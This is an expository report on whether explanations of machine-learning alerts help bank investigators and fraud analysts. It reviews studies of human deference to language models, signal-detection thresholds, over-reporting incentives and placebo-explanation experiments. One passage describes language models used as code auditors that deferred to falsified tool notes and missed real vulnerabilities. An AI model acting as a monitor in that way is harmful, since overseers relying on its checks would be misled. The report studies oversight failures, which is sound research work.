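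The first study recruited 192 participants online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for their best guess. Half then read two arguments written by a language model, one for each option. Everyone then questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, using tips on cross-examining it, and gave a final probability. The median participant spent about seven minutes per question.

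On their own, participants got 55% of the questions right. After questioning the model they got 71%, which was significantly worse than the model's 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they also moved towards the wrong answers. Each participant faced one question on which the model was wrong, and only 72 of the 192 got that question right, compared with the 96 or so expected from tossing a coin.

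Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the correct answer after giving the wrong one in the researchers' earlier tests. An investigator with a table of SHAP contributions can't use either route, because she can't ask the table questions and it contains no contradictory statements.

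Reading arguments for both options made participants defer less to the model. They multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for participants who had not read the arguments. They were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned test of the benefit was not statistically significant. However, participants who had not read the arguments gave probabilities that matched the truth better, because deferring to a model that is right three times in four is a fairly good policy.

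The second study removed several possible reasons for poor checking. The participants were 106 British freelancers who had completed a trial task conscientiously. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and was paid $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave a first probability, read a reasoned answer from GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final probability. They could not use other AI tools. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

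The participants with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, so both groups did about as well as if they had accepted every AI answer without reading it. Another ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer got 73%. Two of those ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, though two others scored 50% and 58%.

The most worrying result is that participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But the increase persisted among the 39 people in a later wave of the study, who received an extra $15 for every correct answer. A supervisor looking only at averages would have missed the problem. Among participants without the list, research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct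 answer, but the model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who simply became more confident in its answers would also have improved on average.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims in its answer. In the phone-repair case, the investigator might check that there were three deposits, that the money left within a day and that the recipient is new. Every check would succeed, because the software took these facts from the bank's own records. The conclusion would then seem better supported, although she would have learned nothing that distinguishes a launderer from an honest shopkeeper.

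Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that web pages were misleading on the same questions the model got wrong, which would have made even an unbiased person surer of the wrong answer. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare people who researched the same questions with and without having seen the model's answer, and ten unaided people are too few for that.

### What this means for "a human will check"

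Banks and regulators often treat human review as the safeguard against a model's mistakes. The second study suggests that review may not be an adequate safeguard when reviewers already know the model's output, even if they have time, money and access to independent sources.

But the participants were not investigators. They answered quiz questions in fields they mostly didn't know, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The biggest difference is the base rate. They were told, correctly, that the model was usually right, whereas an experienced investigator knows that most alerts are false. She may start by believing that this is another busy shopkeeper. If so, the same bias would lead her to look for a reason to close the alert and accept the first one she finds. We can expect from the research on confirmation bias that people will favour whatever they already believe, but we can't predict from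 it alone whether investigators will escalate too much or too little.

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people helped by a model did better on difficult questions than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that the successful participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If so, the participants contributed something useful, but it was knowledge the model lacked rather than skill at judging its arguments. An investigator can contribute such knowledge by knowing, for example, that a weekend market opened last month, but not by rereading transactions the software has already scored.

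### Whether a written narrative persuades more than a list

In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) reviewed 37 papers on explainable AI (XAI) and concluded that some explanations reduce cognitive biases while others strengthen them. They also concluded that these biases influence how designers build explanations and distort the user studies that evaluate them. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the review, proposed remedies for confirmation bias include arguing for alternative answers, showing the system's prediction later and displaying its uncertainty. In Recchia and colleagues' own first study, arguing for alternatives helped when the model was wrong but didn't clearly help overall.

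Banks can now have a language model turn the list of contributions into a case narrative. For the phone-repair shop, the model might write, "The customer is splitting cash deposits to avoid the reporting limit and moving the proceeds through a newly added counterparty." The facts all come from the list, but "to avoid" adds a motive, "proceeds" hints at a crime, and the narrative omits that the account is six years old. If the investigator had read the list instead, she would have had to supply the motive herself and might have noticed that she was guessing.

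There are good reasons to expect an explanation written by a language model to be more persuasive than a list of SHAP contributions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers can mistake polished writing for reliable content, particularly because language models state fabricated facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. A list of SHAP contributions can also mislead, but it can't contain a transaction that isn't in the data. *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) argues that people who use chat to analyse data miss caveats in the middle of a long text, because they remember the beginning and end better, and that they follow the story instead of comparing the evidence carefully. Both papers draw on earlier research, not new experiments on alerts, and Reddy, chief scientist at an AI company, presents his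 arguments as hypotheses for others to test.

The earlier experiment on tutoring decisions supports part of this, because written reasoning misled people while highlighting had no clear effect. The experiment with census data and student records found only a small effect of explanations. These results don't establish that prose persuades people more than a list of the same facts. To test that directly, researchers could show investigators six indicators either as a list or as a paragraph of similar length, on cases with known answers, and record which files they opened afterwards.

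If a bank gave the checking to a second language model, much as security teams use AI assistants to triage alerts, that model might defer to the tool as well. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations audit computer code alongside notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, so the models deferred mainly to evidence for closing the case.

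## How explanations and incentives move the threshold for escalating

After reviewing the phone-repair owner's file, the investigator has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to escalate. Two investigators who read evidence equally well can decide differently because one requires more of it. An explanation could therefore change how well an investigator tells launderers from honest customers, or how much evidence she requires. A bank can't tell these effects apart if it only counts her mistakes. Researchers use signal detection theory to measure them separately.

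### Discrimination and the evidence threshold

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies in any area of psychology where people must tell two types of stimulus apart. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* includes the example of deciding whether a defendant is guilty. For alert review, the theory assumes that each file leaves the investigator with some degree of suspicion. Real cases leave her more suspicious on average than false alarms do, but the two groups overlap, since an honest shop in a busy month can look worse than a careful launderer. In the simplest version, suspicion in each group follows a bell curve of the same width.

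Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The evidence threshold (c) is the level of suspicion at which the investigator escalates, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means she is cautious about escalating, and a lower c means she requires less evidence.

Researchers can't observe her suspicion, but they can calculate both numbers from her decisions on cases whose answers they know. They need her hit rate H, the share of real cases she escalates, and her false-alarm rate F, the share of honest customers she escalates:

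d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose the investigator escalates 40% of real cases and 4% of honest customers. Those positions are −0.25 and −1.75, giving a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 1.0. A colleague who escalates 54% of real cases and 8% of honest customers also has a d′ of 1.5, so he is equally good at telling the groups apart. His c is lower, at about 0.66, because he requires less evidence, and he therefore catches more launderers but also escalates more honest customers.

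### An experiment on recommendations and explanations

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test whether AI advice changes people's thresholds. They recruited 320 people in the UK online and kept 290 after exclusions. Each participant saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They solved ten puzzles with feedback on their answers and then ten without. The advice came from outputs that GPT-4 had generated beforehand, which Benk and Miller calibrated to be right 70% of the time. They assigned participants at random to five groups:

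| What participants had | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | (estimated at 1.16) |
| A yes-or-no recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| A recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations | 0.21 lower |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | 0.09 lower, not significant |

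Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. People with only a recommendation decided fastest, averaging 29 seconds, and people who explored the evidence without one took longest, averaging 49 seconds. Participants given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds significantly between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but the group without AI and the group that explored without a recommendation did not. Every group became better at telling the themes apart with practice, and the group that explored without a recommendation improved most.

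Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because an evaluation of accuracy alone would miss it. Their finding is the most direct experimental support for the worry that explaining alerts leads to more escalation, though the support is weaker than the title suggests.

One reason is that the participants started out very cautious. Even with an explanation, their threshold was about 0.82, so they still leaned towards answering that the theme was absent. If half the sets contained the theme and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold would have been zero, and the explanation would have moved people towards it.

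People could also produce the same numbers by sometimes copying the AI, without changing their standard of evidence. Suppose a participant without AI has a threshold of 1.16 and a d′ of 1.0, and the AI is right on 70% of sets with the theme and 70% of sets without it. If she copied its answer on one puzzle in five and otherwise decided as before, her measured threshold would fall to about 0.85 and her d′ only to about 0.9. This fall in the threshold is nearly as large as the whole effect of the recommendation with an explanation.

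The differences between the AI groups are less certain than their differences from the group that had no AI. Benk and Miller report comparisons with the no-AI group, so it's unclear how much of the extra 0.15 came from the explanation, which was shown with signs of uncertainty. The group without a recommendation had a threshold only 0.10 higher than the group with a bare recommendation. Each phase had ten puzzles, so a few different answers could change one person's measured threshold a lot, although averaging over 290 people reduces this problem.

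Benk and Miller write that expertise gives no protection, because participants who knew more about the task discriminated better but did not have different thresholds. This conclusion needs particular care because they also describe the participants as lay people, and being good at word puzzles is very different from having cleared bank alerts for ten years. Later experiments measured escalation by professional fraud analysts directly.

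### A thousand alerts with a lower threshold

The puzzles can still show how much a threshold shift of this size would matter to a bank. Suppose an investigator with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.0 reviews 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real. The table shows what would happen if her threshold fell as much as the participants' did, and compares this with two other possible effects of an explanation.

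| | Real cases escalated | Honest customers escalated | All escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 1.0 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Threshold falls by 0.19 | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Threshold falls by 0.34 | 27 | 75 | 102 |
| Threshold falls by 0.34, but d′ rises to 2.18 | 33 | 38 | 71 |
| Threshold stays at 1.0, but she escalates one alert in five unread | 26 | 220 | 246 |

A fall of 0.34 in the threshold raises escalations by about three-quarters, from 58 to 102. Of the 44 extra customers, about 7 are launderers and 37 are honest. The share of escalated customers who are launderers drops from 35% to 26%. Her accuracy over all 1,000 alerts falls only from 93% to 90%, so a bank that monitored accuracy might not be alarmed. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an investigator who closed every alert without looking would be right 95% of the time.

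The fourth row shows the result that designers of explanations hope for. The investigator requires less evidence, but the explanation also helps her tell the groups apart, so she catches 13 more launderers without escalating any more honest customers. Benk and Miller found no sign that explanations produced such an improvement in their puzzles.

The last row shows pure push-button review, in which the investigator escalates one alert in five unread because the software flagged it, and reviews the rest as before. She catches about as many real cases as the investigator who lowered her threshold by 0.34, but escalates almost three times as many honest customers. Copying is more harmful here than in the puzzles because the AI's answer in the puzzles could also be no, whereas the software has flagged every alert in the queue. Copying the flag would lower her measured d′ from 1.5 to about 0.8,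 while accepting a lower standard of evidence would leave it unchanged. A bank could therefore distinguish the two by testing investigators on cases with known answers.

### Where the threshold should be

A lower threshold is harmful only if the old one was better, which depends on how bad missed cases and needless escalations are. Let *q* be the probability that a customer is a launderer once the investigator has read the file. Let *M* be the loss from a missed case and *N* the loss from a needless escalation. Closing the alert has an expected loss of *qM*, and escalating it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*N*. Escalating is therefore better when *q* is greater than *N*/(*N* + *M*). If a missed case is five times as bad as a needless escalation, the investigator should escalate when the probability of laundering is above one in six.

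Bayes' theorem turns this rule into a threshold. With two bell curves of equal width, a suspicion of *x* standard deviations above the midpoint has a likelihood ratio of e to the power d′*x*. The investigator should escalate when the prior odds multiplied by this ratio exceed *N*/*M*. If *p* is the base rate in the queue, the best threshold is therefore

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*N*/*M*)]

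For the queue in the example, d′ is 1.5 and (1 − *p*)/*p* is 19. The best threshold then depends only on how much worse a missed case is:

| A missed case is this many times as bad | Best threshold | Real cases escalated | Honest customers escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 22 | 48 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 39 | 225 |
| 50 | −0.65 | 46 | 435 |

When the threshold fell from 1.0 to 0.66, investigators escalated about 37 more honest customers and 7 more launderers. This was an improvement only if missing a launderer is more than about 5.5 times as bad as escalating an honest customer. Experiments on explanations can't settle whether it is, because that depends on how escalation affects the customer and how much the authorities gain from the report.

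The base rate matters as much as the costs. If only 1% of the alerts were real and a missed case were five times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be about 2.0 instead of 0.89. An investigator who moves from a queue with many real cases to one with few should raise the threshold for escalating, even if the screens look the same.

### The investigator's own costs

So far, *M* and *N* have represented the harm to everyone concerned, but the investigator also faces consequences herself. If she closes an alert on someone who turns out to be a major launderer, the decision may end her career. If she escalates an honest customer, a colleague usually closes the case and nobody mentions it again. She may therefore act as if a missed case were 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, even if she agrees that 5 times would be fairer to customers. In the example, she would then escalate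 481 people instead of 70, though she is just as skilled and understands the evidence just as well.

Laboratory research supports the idea that rewards can move a threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which summarises the theory, notes that people can adjust their criterion to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, monkeys judging an uncertain stimulus give the better-rewarded answer more often. The rewards in these tasks are quick and certain, but an investigator may wait years for the consequences of a missed case, and will never face them if nobody discovers it. The penalty she expects is therefore the full penalty multiplied by her estimate of the chance of discovery.

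Push-button review becomes rational when a missed case would harm the investigator enough. An unread alert from this queue has a 5% chance of being real, so an investigator who considers a missed case more than 19 times as bad as a needless escalation is better off, by her own judgment, escalating the alert than closing it unread. Reading the file would still let her close the clearest false alarms. But if she is short of time, escalating unread is the safe choice for her, whether or not the screen has an explanation.

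Explanations may also change these consequences directly. If the shop owner later turned out to be a launderer, the bank's records would show that the investigator closed the alert after seeing a score of 81 and five red flags. She would find that harder to defend than closing an alert with no reasons attached. She could also cite the same flags to justify escalating. She could therefore escalate more often after seeing an explanation, even if it hadn't made her more suspicious. An experiment with anonymous participants and word puzzles can't detect this effect, because nobody will hold a participant responsible for missing a theme.

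In the example, we would expect the threshold to fall by 0.34 if a missed case came to seem about 1.7 times as bad as before. Incentives could easily have a larger effect. At one European bank, for instance, liability shifted towards the investigators. But some incentives raise the threshold. A case team that receives too many weak cases may complain, and managers who measure speed may reward quick closures. FinCEN's relaxed documentation rules should also reduce the work involved in deciding against a report.

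### Why banks may report too much

Banks have a similar problem with the authorities, which Takáts (2006) was the first to analyze formally, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction and receives a high or low signal that is usually right but never certain. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, and the government decides how hard to investigate. If the government successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank pays no fine for reporting an honest customer. The bank can't convey everything it knows in a short report, so the government sees only whether there is a report.

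To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. An examination costs $20, a report costs $100, and the authorities would prosecute 10% of unreported laundering. A transaction with a high signal then has a 32% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.6% chance.

- If the fine is below about $7,600, the bank saves money by examining nothing and risking the fine.
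- If the fine is between $7,600 and about $172,000, the bank examines every transaction and reports those with a high signal.
- If the fine is above $172,000, even a 0.6% chance of laundering is too expensive to leave unreported, and the bank reports everything.

When the bank reports everything, the government learns nothing from a report about which customers to investigate. The government then prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had reported nobody, while the bank still pays for the examinations and the reports. Takáts calls this crying wolf, and shows that it leaves society worse off than having no fines at all. As the fine increases, prosecutions rise and then fall back, a pattern he calls the "Information Laffer curve".

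The jump from selective reporting to reporting everything occurs because the model allows only two signals. A real bank sees many degrees of suspicion, so higher fines should lower the bank's reporting threshold gradually. The bank can then discipline staff for missed cases, so a fine on the institution could affect a decision about one phone-repair shop.

Takáts argues that the government should reduce fines as laundering becomes more harmful, because it will investigate more and so expose more unreported cases. He also suggests a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for every report. The fee would make banks consider how each extra report dilutes the value of the others, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. A bank could do something similar internally by protecting investigators who document a reasonable closure, and by telling investigators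 which of their escalations the case team found groundless.

### Evidence that over-reporting occurs

Takáts tested the model against US data up to 2004. Fines and restitution for these offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were fairly stable. FinCEN warned in 2005 that institutions were becoming convinced that they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, regardless of suspicion.

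These figures fit the model, but they are only national trends. Prosecutions started to fall before FinCEN began levying fines for neglected SARs in 2002, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. FinCEN's warning is better evidence about motives because it describes the behaviour the model predicts.

US banks still have strong reasons to report. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, on TD Bank and others, compared with the $35 million that Takáts gives for FinCEN's SAR-related fines in 2004. The number of SARs rose by about 12% in the three years to fiscal 2025. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), the ten largest filers submitted about 45% of that year's SARs, or roughly 2.1 million. If those ten lowered their thresholds slightly, the national total would rise noticeably.

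The volume doesn't prove over-reporting, because fraud may have grown too. How much the reports help matters more. FinCEN states that 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal branch of the US tax authority in fiscal 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and that about nine in ten of those began with a SAR. This rules out the extreme version of crying wolf, in which reports carry no information. FinCEN also states that 88.6% of the branch's new cases had at least one filing associated with the main subject. This is weaker evidence, because it includes the reports that banks must file on all large cash transactions, and because a filing can be associated with someone without having helped the investigation.

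The Italian researchers Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024) examined the quality of reports more closely in *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions*, comparing banks' reports before and after the authorities inspected them. Banks reported more after an inspection. The increase extended to reports that were financially important and useful to investigators, and was not concentrated among low-quality ones. The study also found suggestive evidence that banks both tried harder and became better at screening. In signal detection terms, inspections may have raised d′ as well as lowering the threshold.

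This is the best evidence against the view that pressure on banks only produces worthless reports. It doesn't refute the model, in which stronger incentives help until they become excessive, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. *From (Possible) Detection to Action* (Nazzari and Aziani, 2025) found that Italian reports may have become less accurate as their number surged. It also found that about 88% of the new criminal proceedings prompted by reports concerned offences other than money laundering, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion. An escalation can therefore be wrong about laundering and still lead to proceedings for another offence, which makes it harder to say which escalations are needless. According to *Anti-money laundering* (Berghella, 2026), the Italian authorities' new instructions aim to improve the quality of reports and avoid automatic reporting.

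### What a needless escalation costs the customer

The phone-repair owner may never know about her case if the team closes it quickly, but if the team contacts her first, she has to find sales records and explain her new supplier, perhaps while the bank delays a payment. Some banks may prefer to close her account rather than keep monitoring it, and a small shop without an account can't easily pay its staff or accept cards.

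The harm from a SAR is less visible. US law forbids the bank to tell her that it has filed one, so she can't correct the mistake about her market sales. The report goes into a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search with FinCEN's own tool. According to FinCEN, officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, including searches by agencies with more direct access. An officer who looks her up for an unrelated reason may see the bank's suspicion without the records that would explain it. Takáts mentions that even Bob Dole, the former Republican leader in the US Senate, was falsely reported for money laundering.

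The bank's staff also lose time. FinCEN estimates that it takes 20 minutes to consider whether a case merits a SAR, so the 44 extra escalations in the example would take nearly 15 hours, not counting the time to build each case. If the team is already fully occupied, it has to take those hours from its work on real cases.

The bank chooses the threshold, but these customers bear much of the harm. A bank that compares only its fines with its staff costs will therefore set the threshold too low, even if it calculates both correctly.

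### When escalations become training labels

A threshold that is too low could also affect which customers later look suspicious. To train a model, a bank needs past cases labelled as suspicious or not. Without confirmed outcomes, it may use its investigators' escalations or the resulting SARs as labels. The model then predicts which cases investigators escalate, which depends only partly on who launders money.

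Suppose that half of the 1,000 alerts involve evening deposits and that evening deposits are irrelevant, so each half contains 25 real cases. The explanation lists evening deposits as a risk indicator, and investigators lower their threshold from 1.0 to 0.66 for those alerts. They escalate about 51 of the 500 with evening deposits and 29 of the 500 without. In the new training data, alerts with evening deposits then appear nearly twice as likely to be suspicious. A model trained on these labels will give evening deposits more weight, and the next explanation will show a larger contribution from them. For the phone-repair owner, two deposits after 6 p.m. might add 8 points instead of 3.

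If investigators then lower their threshold further for evening deposits, the next set of labels will be more distorted. Otherwise the distortion stays roughly constant, because the model's scores already reflect it. The loop can also hide wrongdoing. When investigators regularly close one kind of alert, the bank labels those customers as honest, and their scores fall. Software that automatically closes low-scoring alerts would then keep investigators from seeing the mistakes, unless someone checks a sample of the closures.

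The conditions for such a loop exist. In *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024) argue that banks may struggle to obtain well-labelled data for compliance tasks, and that inadequate or biased data can produce flawed models. Their argument doesn't show that explanations have distorted any bank's labels, or that retraining has made the distortion grow. The loop is plausible, but there is so far little direct evidence that it occurs in banks.

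To find out, a bank would need labels from outside the loop. It could send a random sample of customers, including some the software did not flag, to experienced investigators who have plenty of time and don't see the score or the explanation. If these investigators found evening deposits equally common among suspicious and innocent customers, while the model's weight for such deposits had grown with each retraining, the bank would have good evidence of a loop. The investigators might still share their colleagues' prejudices about cash businesses, so the bank should also compare their labels with confirmed outcomes from the authorities where available.

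## Controlled studies with professional fraud analysts

Two linked experiments, reported in papers from 2021 and 2022, tested explanations on working fraud analysts, using real orders from a large online merchant in late 2019. Studies using word puzzles or apartment prices can show how explanations affect people in general, but not how they affect someone who reviews suspicious cases for a living.

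The merchant's model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. Software accepts orders that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the orders in between, along with some that the merchant's own rules flag. They therefore spend most of their time on orders with the least conclusive scores.

### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three experienced analysts review 1,300 orders in three stages. The analysts first saw only the order data, such as the addresses and the time since the last transaction. In the second stage they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation of it. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. It came from SHAP, LIME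 or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. The analysts could only accept or decline each order.

The analysts judged 62% of orders correctly with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57–60% with explanations. They took about 60 seconds per order with the data alone and 43–50 seconds in the later stages. Jesus and colleagues reported that all three kinds of explanation improved accuracy over the score alone. This improvement was not statistically significant in their own tests, although the researchers who ran the second experiment later described it as significant. The fall from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

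These figures are hard to apply to real work because half the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. The analysts accepted roughly three-quarters of the orders, as people used to mostly legitimate orders might, and they caught only 25–36% of the fraud. Accepting every order would have been right half the time, about as often as the analysts who saw the score were.

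The analysts don't seem to have simply copied the score, since copying should have made them agree with each other more. On a small set of orders that all three reviewed, they agreed moderately well when they saw only the data, but no better than chance once they also saw the score.

### A realistic queue and an escalate button

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new orders in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and each condition had 500 orders. The analysts could also escalate an order to a senior analyst, who might research the buyer online or contact the buyer. The final version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating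 Explainable ML Methods*.

Two new conditions used placebo explanations, the equivalent of sugar pills in a drug trial. If analysts respond to a meaningless list as they do to a real one, the content of the real list can't be causing their response. One placebo listed features picked at random from those the model used. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the buyer's house number or whether the price contained a 4, and coloured each one red or green at random.

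### Percent dollar regret

Some mistakes lose a merchant more money than others, and accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

They estimated that an honest customer later spends three times the value of the current order, so an honest order is worth four times its price. If an analyst declines it, the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later spending. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the price. An accepted fraud costs three times the price, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and risks attracting more fraud and penalties from card processors. With these estimates,

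PDR = (0.8 × value of honest orders declined + 3 × value of frauds accepted) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders)

Suppose an analyst reviews an honest order for $200 and a fraudulent one for $100. Perfect decisions would earn the merchant $800.

- If she accepts both, the merchant loses $300, and the PDR is 37.5%.
- If she declines both, the merchant loses $160, and the PDR is 20%.
- If she declines the honest order and accepts the fraud, the merchant loses $460, and the PDR is 57.5%.

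She is right about one order in each of the first two cases, so her accuracy is 50% in both, but accepting both orders costs the merchant nearly twice as much. The measure counts the senior analyst's decision on an escalated order as correct, so escalation adds nothing to the PDR, but each escalation adds ten minutes to the decision time.

The weights are partly guesswork. Customers had returned 2.3 times on average within a year, which supports the figure for later spending, but the penalty for accepting fraud is based on conversations with the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other combinations of weights, and none produced a significant difference between conditions.

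### What the analysts did

| What the analysts saw | Escalated | Declined | Share of fraud caught | PDR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 5.9% | 22.4% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 2.2% | 17.0% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 3.2% | 13.7% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 2.8% | 15.5% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 2.6% | 12.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
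| Data, score and random features | 1.2% | 13.3% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 1.6% | 12.6% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The analysts escalated about 30 orders in 500 without the score and about 11 with it, a statistically significant drop. With real explanations added, they escalated 13 to 16, which was not significantly different from the score alone. With placebo explanations, they escalated 6 to 8.

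The score also saved an average of 28 seconds per order. About 22 of those seconds came from the ten-minute penalty for escalations, so the analysts worked only slightly faster. Explanations slowed them down again, significantly with SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave the analysts more to read but no new information.

PDR did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. If fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value, accepting every order without review would give a PDR of about 13%. The analysts did better than that in every condition, but explanations did not improve their PDR further.

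The analysts felt better informed with explanations, though. They reported being sure of their decision on 12% of orders with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27–36% with real explanations. They also rated the available information highly more often when they had explanations. With placebos, their confidence fell back to about the level they had with the score alone, so they could evidently tell a sensible list from a meaningless one. But they did not escalate more often when the list was meaningless, or make better decisions when it was sensible.

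### What this means for the claim

The results give some support to the first part of the claim, that explanations cause over-trust. The analysts became more confident without improving, although confidence in their own decisions is not quite the same as trust in the model.

These results don't support the second part, that over-trust leads to needless escalation. Analysts at this merchant escalate an order when they are in doubt, since they can decline it themselves if they are sure it is fraud. We would therefore expect over-trust to reduce escalations or increase declined orders. But the analysts declined significantly fewer orders with SHAP or LIME than with the score alone. They escalated or declined about 19% of orders with the score alone, 15–18% with real explanations and 14% with placebos.

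We can estimate the evidence threshold for declining an order from the published rates, but only roughly, because some orders were escalated. The threshold rises from about 0.60 with the score alone to between 0.71 and 0.85 with real explanations, whereas explanations in the word-puzzle experiment were associated with a lower threshold. The thresholds with the placebos were 0.78 and 0.92, so the content of the explanations probably didn't cause the rise. Any extra list, or the passage of time, may have made the analysts more willing to accept an order.

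### Why a bank might differ

The merchant's explanations showed both red and green features, and orders in the middle of the score range are likely to have some of each. An analyst who was about to decline an order might have seen two green features and reconsidered. Banks that hide the features that lower a score remove this check. Neither experiment included a list of red features alone, which would test whether a one-sided screen inflates suspicion.

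Because the irrelevant facts are coloured at random, the placebos don't push the analyst consistently towards suspicion. They can test whether the presence of a list changes decisions, but measuring how much a list can persuade would require a placebo that was entirely red.

The merchant and the bank also have different incentives to escalate. When the merchant escalates an order, it pays for ten minutes of a senior analyst's time, though the order may be worth very little, and it has no duty to report the buyer. If it accepts a fraud, it loses an amount roughly proportional to the price. With the weights in the PDR, accepting a fraud is 3.75 times as bad as declining an honest order of the same value, so an analyst should decline when the chance of fraud is above about 21%. The penalties a bank investigator fears for missing a launderer aren't tied to the size of the deposits in this way,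 so she has a reason to escalate that the merchant's analysts don't have.

The analysts may also have had better judgement to begin with, because they normally learn from their mistakes through feedback that bank investigators seldom get. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the merchant finds out that the order was fraudulent. In interviews after the experiment, the analysts mentioned the regular feedback they receive at work, including examples of orders they got wrong.

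### How strong the evidence is

The experiment is more relevant to alert review than laboratory studies are because it used real orders, experienced staff and an escalation button. Employees of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, took part in both experiments. They had no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't help, so the negative result is more credible.

The main weakness is that there were only three analysts. They were the whole team available for this work, so Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't have recruited more at the same merchant. The statistical tests indicate whether the same three people would probably show the same pattern on further orders, but provide little evidence about other analysts. The interviews suggest that habits vary a lot, and in a group this small, one person's habits can decide the result. One analyst stopped using explanations when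 they didn't make sense, while another read them carefully and double-checked them.

The analysts also all saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP, and finally the placebos. The share of orders they accepted rose from 72% in the first stage to almost 86% with the placebos. Reviewing so many honest orders could by itself have made them more willing to accept orders, and this could account for some of the fall in escalations after the score appeared. It may also be why they escalated significantly more often with SHAP than with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end.

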